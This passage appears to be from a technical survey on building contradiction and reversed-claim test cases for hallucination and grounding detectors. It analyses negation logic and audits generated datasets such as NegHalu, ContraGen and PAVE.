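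The expected verdict in Xu's VitaminC test is also disputable. VitaminC's passages come from Wikipedia edits, so the later one may just update the earlier one. A date in the claim may be enough to decide between them. The two trial sentences avoid this problem because they describe the same result from the same trial.

If a detector can answer "conflicting", that is the natural verdict to expect. For a three-way detector, it is more informative to report how often it gives each verdict and leave this condition out of the accuracy score. If a two-way detector is meant to stop doubtful claims, a tester could reasonably expect "ungrounded", but this is a decision about acceptable risk and doesn't follow from the evidence.

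### Prompts for writing the contradictory passage

Adding a single "not" reverses the trial sentence. Real evidence is often several sentences long, so researchers have used language models to write the contradictory version.

Si and colleagues needed evidence for and against causal claims. To produce the refuting evidence, they had GPT-4 write the opposite of a stated effect, then reason step by step from the original cause to that opposite effect. They used this reasoning as the refuting evidence. In the prompt for the first step, they told GPT-4 not to add unnecessary information and to use "creative methods instead of simply adding negative words".

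The ban on extra information helps keep the opposite sentence on the same subject. Avoiding negative words makes the reversal less obvious but can weaken the contradiction. In the prompt's example, the original claim is that a Power Rangers sequel was unlikely, and the "opposite" is that one is still possible, but both can be true. A better opposite for the drug trial sentence would be "In the 2024 trial, blood pressure in patients over 60 was no lower with the drug than without it".

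The restriction also applies only to the opposite sentence. For the evidence itself, Si and colleagues' prompt lets the model add new factual conditions when the reasoning requires them. Annotators then had to edit and filter the results, including removing evidence that did not match its label.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave GPT-5 a scientific claim and its evidence, and asked it to write the same number of statements opposing the original findings, matching the original style, tone and complexity. They told the model not to simply negate statements with "not" and suggested three alternatives: changing the findings, citing results from different methods, or focusing on other variables that lead to the opposite conclusion.

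Matching the number and style of the statements prevents a detector from recognising the false evidence by its length or tone. The suggested alternatives are riskier because they may not produce a contradiction. Changing the finding to "the drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60" contradicts the trial sentence, but changing the variable could give "the drug had no effect on heart rate in patients over 60", which is compatible with it.

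In one example from Yang and colleagues, the original evidence is that metformin, a diabetes drug, helped clear lung scarring in mice by activating an enzyme called AMPK. A conflicting statement is that activating AMPK did not reduce scarring activity in cells from human patients' lungs. Both findings could be correct, because a treatment can work in mice and fail in isolated human cells. A third statement, that metformin is unlikely to reverse established scarring, contradicts the original evidence more directly.

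The researchers kept the original answer as the correct one for these cases and labelled each statement as true or false. For logic problems, GPT-5 could add statements that led to a conflicting conclusion, and annotators relabelled every case. If the lines of reasoning disagreed, the answer became "Uncertain". The dataset therefore has two rules for mixed evidence, which is reasonable for separate tasks but would make a combined accuracy figure hard to interpret.

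Other prompts make the contradiction more obvious. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a "clear contradiction" of a sentence from US federal regulations, and acknowledges that the results may be easy to detect. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses separate prompts to change names and to change meaning, followed by a human audit.

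The best prompt for a grounding test probably combines Si and colleagues' ban on extra information with Yang and colleagues' requirement of matching style and length. It should also tell the model to keep the same study, people and outcome. It doesn't need to forbid the word "not", because a plain negation is often the surest way to get a contradiction.

### Contradictions within and between documents

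Retrieved documents can conflict in less direct ways than the two trial sentences. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran generated cases of three types:

- *Self-contradiction*: one document contains conflicting information.
- *Pair contradiction*: two documents conflict with each other.
- *Conditional contradiction*: two documents are compatible until a third makes them conflict.

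The drug trial can illustrate the conditional type. According to one document, the drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60. According to another, it did not lower blood pressure in group B. These statements are compatible until a third document reveals that group B consisted of all the patients over 60. A detector that compares the claim with one document at a time will miss the conflict, because neither the second nor the third document contradicts the claim on its own.

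Gokul and colleagues tested language models as "context validators", which check retrieved documents for contradictions before another model uses them. In one task, they told the model the type of contradiction and asked it to list the documents involved. This is a useful addition to a yes-or-no test because a model could correctly report a conflict but list the wrong documents.

Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *ContraGen*, extended the approach to longer business documents. They generated 84 policies, reports and other texts for a fictional aerospace company. To add a contradiction within a document, they used three prompts:

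1. Select an important, specific sentence.
2. Write one or two sentences that directly contradict it, without hedging words such as "may" or "however".
3. Blend the contradiction into the document, away from the original sentence.

To create a contradiction between documents, they put the new statement into a second document and left out the original sentence. They used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how predictable the text was before and after the change, and regenerated the new version if it became too unpredictable. This limits awkward writing but does not check whether the statements conflict.

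This construction fits the four conditions well. The selected sentence can serve as the claim, which the original document supports and the second document contradicts. Using both documents gives conflicting evidence, and a document on another part of the same subject can provide the "neither" condition.

The examples in the prompt are less reliable. They cover dates, numbers, authority, procedures, policy reversals and specificity. The specificity example pairs a training policy that applies to all offices worldwide with a statement that it applies to the Asia-Pacific offices. A worldwide policy includes those offices, so the two statements conflict only if the second means that the policy applies nowhere else. This matters because specificity accounts for 40 of the 177 category labels given to the contradictions.

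Blending can also make it unclear whether a document still contains its contradiction. Human reviewers noticed a contradiction in only 54% of the documents that were supposed to have one. Mantravadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions were subtle, but some may have been lost in the rewriting, and annotators did have to check whether each one had survived. The expected verdict is still correct if reviewers overlooked a contradiction but wrong if the rewriting removed it, and the 54% figure doesn't distinguish these cases.

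The researchers then compared three ways of detecting contradictions between passages: an NLI model, a GPT-4o judge, and a weighted combination of the two. Human annotators decided which pairs conflicted.

| Method | Same document: accuracy | Same document: F1 | Different documents: accuracy | Different documents: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 41.1% | 52.6% | 29.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o judge | 82.3% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 49.4% |
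| Combination | 90.1% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 64.9% |

The accuracy figures for different documents are misleading because the published precision and recall imply that only 65 of the 426 pairs were real contradictions. A detector that always answered "no contradiction" would get 84.7% accuracy, more than the judge and only about three points less than the combination. F1 is more informative here. The judge found 89.2% of the real contradictions, but only 34.1% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions.

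The test pairs came from the detectors' output, and any planted contradictions they missed were added by hand. Most of the pairs from different documents were false alarms by the NLI model, so it would probably score better on a random sample. These results cover only conflicts between passages, while a grounding detector must also decide how the conflict affects a particular claim.

### Position, length and share of the context

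The effect of a contradictory passage can depend on where it appears. Tao and colleagues found that all six models used more of the context when the factual sentences came first than when the false ones did. The difference was largest for Llama 3.2 90B, which used 74.4% of the context with the factual sentences first and 64.4% with the false ones first.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to a model's summary by comparing the summary's probability with and without that passage. When the passages described different people with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution for Llama 3.1 8B. These cases had about three passages on average, so equal use would give each one about a third. After the researchers shuffled the passages, whichever passage came first still accounted for 59.0%, which suggests that position mattered more than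 content.

Neither experiment tested grounding verdicts, but the risk is easy to control. A tester can run every case that contains both sentences twice, once in each order, and score the two runs as a pair. A detector that always follows the first sentence will answer "supported" in one order and "contradicted" in the other, which an average over all the cases could hide.

The context with both sentences is about twice as long as the context with one, so a change of verdict could come from the extra text. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the judge found 85.3% of contradictions when the new passage made a single claim and 84.3% when the contradiction was among five consistent claims. Its precision fell from 92.1% to 81.9% because it raised more false alarms on consistent passages. Long contexts without a contradiction are therefore an important control, since a test with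 only contradictory contexts would not reveal these false alarms.

These passages were still fairly short, and results from a few sentences may not carry over to a detector that reads whole reports. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) reviewed benchmarks for hallucination detectors and found a severe shortage of RAG tests with long contexts.

The contradictory passage's share of the context is a separate variable, because one reversed sentence can appear among two supporting sentences or ten in contexts of the same total length. Share can change the expected verdict under the VeriTrail instructions, since an annotator might decide that ten supporting passages outweigh one contradictory passage and choose "supported". A rule that requires "conflicting" whenever both kinds of passage appear gives the same verdict regardless of their proportions. The scoring formula that subtracts one maximum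 from another also ignores the number of passages, because it uses only the strongest one on each side.

For the drug claim, a tester can hold length steady by giving every context two sentences. One context pairs the original trial sentence with a neutral one, such as "The 2024 trial recruited patients at twelve hospitals", and another pairs the reversed trial sentence with the same neutral one. The conflicting context has both trial sentences, and the "neither" context has the neutral sentence and the one about measuring blood pressure at every visit. Running all four contexts in both sentence orders gives eight inputs for one claim. To study the effect of each finding's share of the context, the tester can then add passages that repeat one finding, and add neutral sentences to the other contexts to keep the lengths equal.

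## When a reversed claim is not a contradiction

A tester who reverses a claim and flips its label assumes that evidence supporting the original claim contradicts the new one, and vice versa. The safest reversal is a *strict negation*, which is true exactly when the original is false. For the drug claim, that is "The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60". But even a strict negation sometimes leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and many sentences that look like strict negations are not.

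### What strict negation does to each relation

The effect of a strict negation follows from the definitions of the three relations. Consider every situation in which the evidence would be true:

- If the evidence supports the claim, the claim is true in all of these situations. The negation is false in all of them, so the evidence contradicts it.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the claim is false in all of them. The negation is true in all of them, so the evidence supports it.
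- If the evidence does not address the claim, the claim is true in some of them and false in others. The same goes for the negation, so the evidence does not address it either.

This assumes that the evidence is consistent, because no situation makes self-contradictory evidence true.

MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, get the same result from a finer scheme. They distinguish seven relations between two statements and work out what follows when relations are chained. Two of the seven amount to support, two to contradiction and three to neither. Adding a negation turns support into contradiction and vice versa, but a relation that was neither remains neither.

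Two-way labels don't record this difference. The trial sentence supports neither "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients under 40" nor "The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients under 40", so both are ungrounded. After a strict negation, a tester can always change "grounded" to "ungrounded", but can change "ungrounded" to "grounded" only if the evidence contradicted the original claim. Only half of the claims labelled "hallucinated" in HalluGuard's synthetic data contradicted their document, so negating all of them and relabelling them "faithful" would mislabel half of them.

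Seo and colleagues built NegHalu, a dataset of negated statements, by flipping labels in both directions. One question was which male actor starred in *The Messenger*, and the evidence listed Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole as its stars. The answer "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" was labelled "hallucinated", so the researchers labelled the negated answer, "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen", as "not hallucinated". But the evidence doesn't mention Michael Sheen, and a film can have three stars, so strictly the evidence neither supports nor contradicts either answer. The new label is reasonable only if we assume the list of stars is complete.

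Negating the evidence is riskier than negating the claim. Suppose the evidence is "The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points in patients over 60", which supports the claim that the drug lowered blood pressure. Its strict negation, "The drug did not lower blood pressure by 12 points in patients over 60", is still true if blood pressure fell by 5 points, so it doesn't contradict the claim. Evidence usually has more detail than the claim, and a negation may deny only that detail. Strictly negating the evidence is sure to contradict a supported claim only when the two are equivalent. Otherwise the tester has to deny the part of the evidence that implies the claim.

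### Contradictory and contrary reversals

Replacing "lowered" with "raised" gives a contrary of the drug claim, while "did not lower" gives its contradictory. The table compares the three versions with different findings about patients over 60.

| Evidence | The drug lowered blood pressure | The drug did not lower blood pressure | The drug raised blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure | supported | contradicted | contradicted |
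| The drug raised blood pressure | contradicted | supported | supported |
| The drug had no effect on blood pressure | contradicted | supported | contradicted |
| The drug did not lower blood pressure | contradicted | supported | not addressed |
| The drug did not raise blood pressure | not addressed | not addressed | contradicted |

When the original claim is false, negating it always produces a true claim, but replacing it with a contrary may produce another false one, because contraries can both be false. For example, if the drug had no effect, it neither lowered nor raised anything. A tester who changes "lowered" to "raised" and labels the new claim "supported" will mark a detector wrong for correctly rejecting it.

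A contrary is stronger than the contradictory. If the drug raised blood pressure, then it did not lower it, but if it did not lower blood pressure, it did not necessarily raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) explains that a statement has only one contradictory, apart from differences in wording, but can have several contraries. "The drug raised blood pressure" and "The drug had no effect on blood pressure" are both contraries of "The drug lowered blood pressure", so an instruction to write "the opposite" doesn't determine which statement to write.

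MacCartney and Manning note that most antonyms are contraries, because they leave a middle ground. They also show why contraries can't be chained. If the evidence excludes one statement, and that statement excludes a second, the evidence might support the second, exclude it or leave it open. *NatLogAttack* (2023), which generates difficult test cases for NLI models, therefore uses antonyms only to create contraries, uses negation words to create contradictories, and never replaces the same word twice when building contraries.

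### Replacements that exclude nothing

Some replacements don't even produce a contrary. COVID-Fact, a dataset whose false claims came from automatic word replacement, includes the claim "Suspicions grow that nanoparticles in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trigger rare allergic reactions". The reversed version changes "rare" to "systemic". Saakyan and colleagues present this as a case where changing one adjective changes whether the claim is true. But "rare" describes how often a reaction occurs and "systemic" describes how much of the body it affects, so a reaction can be both, and evidence of rare reactions doesn't show that they aren't systemic.

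The claim is about suspicions, so a better adjective would not have fixed it. Some people may increasingly suspect that the nanoparticles trigger allergic reactions while others increasingly suspect that they don't. A contradiction has to deny that suspicions are growing: "Suspicions are not growing that nanoparticles in the vaccine trigger rare allergic reactions".

Other replacements in COVID-Fact have the same weakness. One attributes an action by the FDA, the US drug regulator, to the World Health Organization, although both bodies could have acted. Another changes "human ACE2" to "bat ACE2", but both humans and bats have the ACE2 protein. Changing "the final stage" to "the first stage" is more likely to produce a contradiction, since one process is rarely at both stages at once.

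A reversed claim contradicts the evidence only if the subject cannot have both properties. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) studied contradictions in relations that allow only one value, such as a person's place of birth. Evidence that someone was born in Paris contradicts the claim that they were born in Rome, but someone who worked in Paris may also have worked in Rome. The full sentences must be incompatible, not just the swapped words. Nothing is both a cat and a dog, but, as MacCartney and Manning point out, an animal that eats cats may also eat dogs.

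### Wording that changes what a negation denies

Even a tester who wants a strict negation can put the "not" in the wrong place. The table gives an example of each kind of problematic wording. Some of the risky reversals are contraries, which still work if the evidence supports the original claim. Others can be true together with the original or can be read in two ways.

| Wording | Original | Risky reversal | Correct reversal |
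|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The drug lowered blood pressure because it relaxed the arteries | The drug did not lower blood pressure because it relaxed the arteries | Either the drug did not lower blood pressure, or relaxed arteries were not the reason |
| "All" | All patients improved | No patients improved | Not all patients improved |
| "Some" | Some patients improved | Some patients did not improve | No patients improved |
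| Compound claim | The drug lowered blood pressure and heart rate | The drug lowered neither blood pressure nor heart rate | The drug failed to lower at least one of blood pressure and heart rate |
| Presupposition | The drug stopped working after six months | The drug did not stop working after six months | Either the drug had never worked, or it still worked after six months |
| Hedge | The drug may lower blood pressure | The drug may not lower blood pressure | The drug cannot lower blood pressure |
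| Double negative | Side effects are not uncommon | Side effects are not common | Side effects are uncommon |

### Scope

The risky reversal in the scope example has two readings. It can mean that the drug failed to lower blood pressure and that relaxed arteries explain the failure. It can also mean that the drug did lower blood pressure, but for another reason. Evidence that the drug lowered blood pressure in some unstated way would contradict the first reading but not settle the second.

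Linguists distinguish negation of a whole sentence from negation of a phrase within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on negation illustrates this with two sentences that differ only in word order. "With no job will I be happy" means no job would make the speaker happy, while "With no job I will be happy" means the speaker would be happy without a job.

A rewrite that negates only a phrase can leave the claim intact. The answer to one NegHalu question about the nationality of a man's wife was "American". The first rewrite was "American, not British", which has the required "not" but gives the same nationality. The correct reversal is "not American". Similarly, "Patients who did not take the drug had lower blood pressure" does not contradict "Patients who took the drug had lower blood pressure", because it is about a different group.

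Such sentences may be difficult for detectors too. In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) built NLI pairs in which the first text negates only part of a clause and the second gives a possible interpretation of the first. Language models did worse on these pairs than on existing negation tests. *Thunder-NUBench* (2025) tests whether models can distinguish standard sentence negation from local negation, other contradictions and paraphrases. Its categories would also be useful for sorting the output of a tool that writes reversals.

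### Quantifiers

Changing "all" to "no" gives a contrary, which can be false even when the original claim is false. If 40 of 50 patients improved, "All patients improved" and "No patients improved" are both false, while the contradiction of the first, "Not all patients improved", is true.

When a claim uses "some", adding "not" to the verb doesn't reverse it. "Some patients improved" and "Some patients did not improve" can both be true of the same group of patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) calls such pairs *subcontraries*, which can both be true but cannot both be false. Using an antonym instead has the same problem. "Everyone was early" excludes "Everyone was late", but "Someone was early" is compatible with "Someone was late".

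A system that assigns labels by logical rules can also mishandle quantifiers. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) points out that MacCartney and Manning's model treats "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as unrelated. The two statements are contradictory, because if every dog does not eat, then no dog eats. The paper adds rules for pairs of quantifiers to handle such cases.

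The drug claim uses the plural "patients over 60" without a quantifier. People tend to read a negated plural as a denial about the whole group, so "The kids aren't sleeping" suggests that none of them is asleep. On that reading, "The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60" means that it lowered blood pressure in none of them. Trials usually report averages, so a tester can remove the ambiguity by writing "average blood pressure" in both the evidence and the claim.

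### Compound claims

By De Morgan's laws, the contradictory of a claim that joins two statements with "and" is that at least one of them is false. To contradict a claim that uses "or", such as "The drug lowered blood pressure or heart rate", a tester has to deny both parts.

When the original claim is true, denying one part of it is enough to contradict the evidence. In NegHalu, an accurate answer described Bayern Munich as a team that plays football and is based in Germany. The negated answer denied only that the team plays football, and the evidence still contradicted it.

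Reversing false claims takes more care. Another NegHalu statement was that Admiral Aylmer became a baron in 1782 and took command of British forces in North America in 1783. According to the evidence, he died in 1720. Seo and colleagues denied both parts, and the result was true because both parts were false. If only the second part had been false, denying both would have replaced one false statement with another.

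In English, it is hard to deny two claims together without seeming to deny each one. Aristotle noticed that answering "no" when asked whether Coriscus and Callias are at home suggests that both are out. Similarly, "The drug did not lower blood pressure and heart rate" suggests that it lowered neither, so the correct reversal in the table uses "at least one of". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* avoids the problem by leaving out questions whose conjunctions would need rewriting. A detector that splits answers into single facts can also avoid it if the tester reverses each fact after the split.

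### Presuppositions

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "The drug stopped working after six months" presupposes that the drug worked before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many expressions that carry presuppositions, including "stop", "know", clauses with "before", and descriptions that begin with "the". Negating a sentence normally leaves its presuppositions in place, and linguists use this as a test for presupposition. "The drug did not stop working after six months" still suggests that it worked at first.

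If the evidence reports that the drug never worked, neither sentence seems right. Philosophers disagree about such cases. The standard example is "The king of France is bald", when France has no king. Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson held that sentences like this and their negations are neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell held that the original is false, and that its negation is false if it means that France has a king who isn't bald, but true if it only denies that France has a bald king.

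The dispute matters only when the presupposition fails. Evidence that supports the original claim must also support its presupposition, so the ordinary negation contradicts that evidence. But if the original claim is wrong because the drug never worked, a tester can't assume that "did not stop working" is right. It is simpler to split the claim into "The drug worked for the first six months" and "The drug did not work after six months" and reverse each separately.

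### Hedges

"The drug may lower blood pressure" and "The drug may not lower blood pressure" can both be true, as they are when nobody knows whether the drug works. "The drug cannot lower blood pressure" contradicts the first claim. "Patients must stop taking the drug" and "Patients must not stop taking the drug" are only contraries, meaning that both can be false, because patients may be free to choose. "Patients need not stop taking the drug" contradicts the first of these.

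Reports of beliefs are harder to reverse. "The researchers do not believe that the drug works" is literally true if they have no opinion, but people usually take it to mean that they believe the drug doesn't work. If the evidence shows that the researchers are undecided, it logically supports the negated claim, but many careful readers would still reject that claim. A tester should either state the intended meaning or leave such claims out.

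Prefixes such as "un-" can also change the strength of a negation. An event with an even chance is neither likely nor unlikely, so "unlikely" is a contrary of "likely". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether a negation was written as a prefix or as "not", even on content the paper treats as identical. A test that mixes the two forms could therefore measure sensitivity to wording as well as to meaning.

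### Double negatives

Two negatives don't always cancel out. "Not uncommon" is weaker than "common", because something of middling frequency is neither common nor uncommon. If a tester simplifies "Side effects are not uncommon" to "Side effects are common" and then adds "not", the result is "Side effects are not common", which can be true at the same time as the original. Deleting "not" from the original gives its contradictory, "Side effects are uncommon".

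NegHalu's rejected cases include a similar mistake. The question was what profession Am Rong and Alexandre Rockwell have in common, and the original answer, labelled as hallucinated, was that they are not in the same profession. This was rewritten to say that they are "not both filmmakers". Two people in different professions can't both be filmmakers unless one has several professions, so the rewrite largely agrees with the answer it was supposed to reverse. Removing the negation would have given the correct reversal, "Alexandre Rockwell and Am Rong are in the same profession".

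Some sentences with several negatives are too confusing to use. "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" literally means that people can ignore any head injury, however trivial, but most readers understand it as advice to take every injury seriously. Negating the literal meaning would produce a claim that agrees with what the writer intended.

### True negations that do not answer the question

A strict negation can also be true and still be a bad answer. Seo and colleagues discuss the question "Which industry do Richard Hawley and Chicago's Catherine belong to?" and the hallucinated answer "Richard Hawley is a chef". They checked by hand for errors like the negated answer, "Richard Hawley is not a chef", which they say "would contradict known facts about Richard Hawley".

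This explanation is puzzling. Hawley is an English musician, so the negated answer, which says he is not a chef, is almost certainly true. If he were a chef, the original answer would be true, and its only fault would be that it didn't address the question properly. The more obvious problem with the negated answer is that it doesn't name an industry.

The instructions for writing the negations may have added to the confusion. They required GPT-4o to change the label and make the result "align with real-world facts and commonsense". Reversing a true statement makes it false, so GPT-4o couldn't meet both requirements when the original was true.

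The right verdict on the Hawley answer depends on the detector's task. A detector that also checks relevance could reasonably reject it. A grounding detector should judge only whether the evidence supports the statement. Evidence that Hawley is a musician doesn't strictly rule out a second career as a chef, so "not addressed" would be a defensible verdict on both versions.

The same problem appears in another NegHalu case, where a user asked for films like *Fight Club* and the original reply recommended *Panic Room* as a similar film. The rewrite was "Sure, Panic Room is not a similar movie". This correctly negates the claim about the film but no longer makes sense as a recommendation, and the check rejected it.

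A tester can avoid these problems by combining the question and answer into one claim before reversing it. The hallucinated answer about Hawley would become "Richard Hawley and Catherine both belong to the restaurant industry", and its contradictory would be "Richard Hawley and Catherine do not both belong to the restaurant industry". The evidence supports the second claim only if it shows that at least one of them does not belong to the restaurant industry.

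## Errors and unintended information in generated reversals

Even when a tester specifies the exact reversal, a language model may not produce it. The model can add a fact, omit one, drift to another topic, reverse only part of the claim, or change the claim's tone or certainty. The table gives an illustrative example of each error for the claim "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60".

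| Error | Faulty output | Relation to the trial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 and caused dizziness | contradicted, but the dizziness is a second reason to reject it |
| Lost fact | The drug raised blood pressure | contradicted or not addressed, depending on which patients it covers |
| Drift to another topic | The drug caused dizziness in patients over 60 | not addressed |
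| Partial reversal | The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60, and the fall lasted six months | contradicted, but the claim also conflicts with itself |
| Changed certainty | Some doctors doubt that the drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | not addressed |

One output can contain several errors. "The drug raised blood pressure and caused dizziness" adds a side effect and omits the patients' age. Without the age, the claim might describe patients in general, and a drug can raise average blood pressure across all patients while lowering it in those over 60. The trial sentence therefore no longer clearly contradicts even the first half of the claim.

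### An extra reason to reject the claim

The dizziness is *unintended information*, meaning content in a reversed text that was neither in the original nor needed to reverse it. The trial sentence contains nothing about dizziness, so a two-way detector should reject the claim even if the rest is correct. The next table compares the correct verdicts with an imaginary detector's verdicts when it treats "raised" and "lowered" as the same.

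| Claim: in patients over 60, the drug... | Correct verdict | Detector that ignores direction |
|---|---|---|
| lowered blood pressure | grounded | grounded |
| raised blood pressure | ungrounded | grounded |
| lowered blood pressure and caused dizziness | ungrounded | ungrounded |
| raised blood pressure and caused dizziness | ungrounded | ungrounded |

This detector would get a perfect score on a test with only the first and last claims, because only the second claim exposes its mistake. Three-way verdicts would also help, because the detector would label the last claim "not addressed" when the correct verdict is "contradicted".

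The problem remains if a detector splits an answer into smaller statements but then combines the verdicts. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard practice of giving a whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. In its example, an answer gives the correct date and place of the Battle of Gettysburg, but the whole answer counts as unfaithful because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a figure missing from the source.

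Real detectors often catch such additions. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 language-model answers that people checked against source documents. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83.2% of the answers that contradicted their source and 74.1% of those that only added content the source didn't mention, a difference that was not statistically significant. A detector therefore has a good chance of correctly flagging a reversed claim because of an added side effect, without detecting the reversal.

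Added facts are a bigger problem when the reversal is meant to produce a supported claim. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite a false statement about a railway station to agree with a source text. According to the source, local people nickname the station the Taj Mahal. GPT-3.5 wrote that they call it this because of its "Moorish architecture", which the source doesn't mention. The new statement is not supported, so the intended label is wrong in both a two-way and a three-way test. Si and colleagues' ban on extra information is a sensible precaution against both problems.

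### Incomplete reversals and changes of topic

Li and colleagues also found that when asked for contradictions, the chat versions of Llama 2 tended to write neutral sentences, which changed part of the meaning without creating a conflict. Larger models were not notably better, judging by how much their rewritten examples helped to train smaller models.

GPT-3.5 wrote better reversals when it could do the underlying task well. It classified the sentiment of reviews with up to about 93% accuracy, and its rewritten reviews improved the smaller models by about 11 percentage points. On TACRED, a difficult dataset about relations between named entities, it scored only 22% F1, and its examples made the smaller models about 4 points worse. This fits Gardner and colleagues' argument that a program must be able to do a task before it can reliably change an example's correct label. Models have improved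 greatly since 2023, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but newer models still make the same kinds of error.

Partial reversals are a particular risk in longer texts. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for improving rewrites through repeated feedback, reports that earlier methods often changed mentions of an entity only partly, so the classifier's prediction stayed the same. It also reports that feedback about which words mattered most to the classifier worked less well than other kinds. This is further evidence against COVID-Fact's approach of relying on a single salient word.

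*Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a news classification example in which Llama 3 70B inserted terms such as "stock market" into a sports story to turn it into a business story. The text was still about a baseball game and a famous pitcher. A model checking the label might give some weight to the inserted terms, which a person might ignore. Rewritten evidence has the same problem if it reverses a trial's conclusion but keeps the measurements that support the original one.

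Even small edits need checking. Seo and colleagues ran three GPT-4o checks on their single-"not" rewrites and still had to correct 27 of the 1,950 statements by hand because they were nonsensical or false.

### False evidence written by GPT-4o

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* describes *PAVE* (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), a test of how language models respond when evidence conflicts with what they already know. The researchers took 10,866 claims from the fact-checking collections QuanTemp (numerical claims), PolitiFact (American politics) and Snopes (rumours). Each claim came with a true or false rating and real evidence. GPT-4o then wrote two kinds of *counterfactual evidence*, intended to point to the opposite verdict.

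For entity-level evidence, GPT-4o listed the names, dates and other entities that directly affected the verdict, then replaced each one separately with a different entity of the same type. The researchers required a minimum number of entities so that there would be enough to change, but the paper gives this number as five in one place and ten in another.

Replacing many entities can change the subject of the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is about American air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in 2025. The original evidence describes an American campaign there that began in March 2025, during Donald Trump's second term. The new evidence describes a campaign in Oman in March 2026, during "Joe Biden's second term". Biden had no second term, and a campaign in another country a year later wouldn't rule out the strikes in Yemen. A better reversal would keep the country and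 date but state that there were no strikes.

For semantic-level evidence, the researchers gave GPT-4o the claim and its rating, then asked for "realistic but fabricated evidence to refute it" if the claim was true, or evidence to support it if the claim was false. The printed prompt does not include the original evidence or specify which details to keep, so GPT-4o has much more freedom than it would if asked to reverse one finding in an existing passage. The researchers acknowledge that the method may introduce "unintended factual changes" as well as unnatural or repetitive wording.

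### The audit of 100 cases

To check the results, the researchers sampled 100 cases from the finished dataset, balancing the sample across the three collections, the two kinds of evidence and the two ratings. Three annotators judged each case on four questions, and the majority decided whether it passed:

| Question | Entity-level | Semantic-level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence still about the same claim or event? | 96% | 94% | 95% |
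| Does it introduce the intended conflict? | 94% | 88% | 91% |
| Does it point to the intended wrong verdict? | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| Is it fluent and free of obvious signs of generation? | 94% | 90% | 92% |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76. This statistic corrects for chance agreement, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The sample is too small to show that entity-level evidence is better. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 50 cases of each kind, so the gap on intended conflict comes from three entity-level failures against six semantic-level ones. On the intended verdict, which the paper calls label consistency, the gap comes from five failures against seven. The 95% confidence intervals for the label consistency pass rates overlap heavily, running from about 79% to 96% for entity-level evidence and 74% to 93% for semantic-level evidence.

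The researchers counted a case as valid only if it passed the first three questions, but they published a separate pass rate for each question. The share of valid semantic-level cases could therefore be anywhere from 68%, if every failure was in a different case, to 86%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. For entity-level evidence, the range is 80% to 90%.

Evidence that passes the third question also may not strictly contradict the claim. The annotators judged whether the evidence gave a misleading "verification signal", and a passage can make a claim seem less likely without implying that it is false.

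### Rising premiums as evidence of bankruptcy

One semantic-level example uses the claim that Mitt Romney gave Massachusetts a government health care system that was bankrupting the state. The broadcaster Glenn Beck made the claim in a webcast, and Richert (2009) rated it false for PolitiFact in *Beck claims universal health care is driving Massachusetts’ deficit*. GPT-4o therefore had to write evidence that supported the claim.

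The new evidence describes a backlash against the law over rising premiums and limited access to care. Critics think the law has not kept its promises, and Brian Rosman has distanced himself from the initial celebration. The passage was supposed to support a claim about the state's finances, but it does not address them, since residents can pay higher premiums while the state remains solvent.

The passage shifts from bankruptcy to premiums, replaces a factual finding with critics' opinions, and adds a real person, Brian Rosman. Health Action 2017's conference profile *Brian Rosman* lists him as research director of Health Care For All Massachusetts and presents the state's reforms favourably. The change of opinion invented for him does not support the claim about bankruptcy, but a model trained on information about his views might rate the whole passage as less reliable because of it.

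The original evidence, as printed, doesn't address bankruptcy either. It mentions only that Romney signed the law nearly five years earlier and that many people saw it as a blueprint for federal legislation. This text matches the opening of *‘RomneyCare’ Facts and Falsehoods*, a FactCheck.org article. The claim's "false" rating comes from PolitiFact's investigation rather than the printed evidence, so the label is suitable for fact-checking but not for a grounding test.

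To support the claim, GPT-4o could have written "The cost of the health care law that Mitt Romney signed is bankrupting Massachusetts". This sentence is less subtle than the passage about premiums, but its correct verdict is clear.

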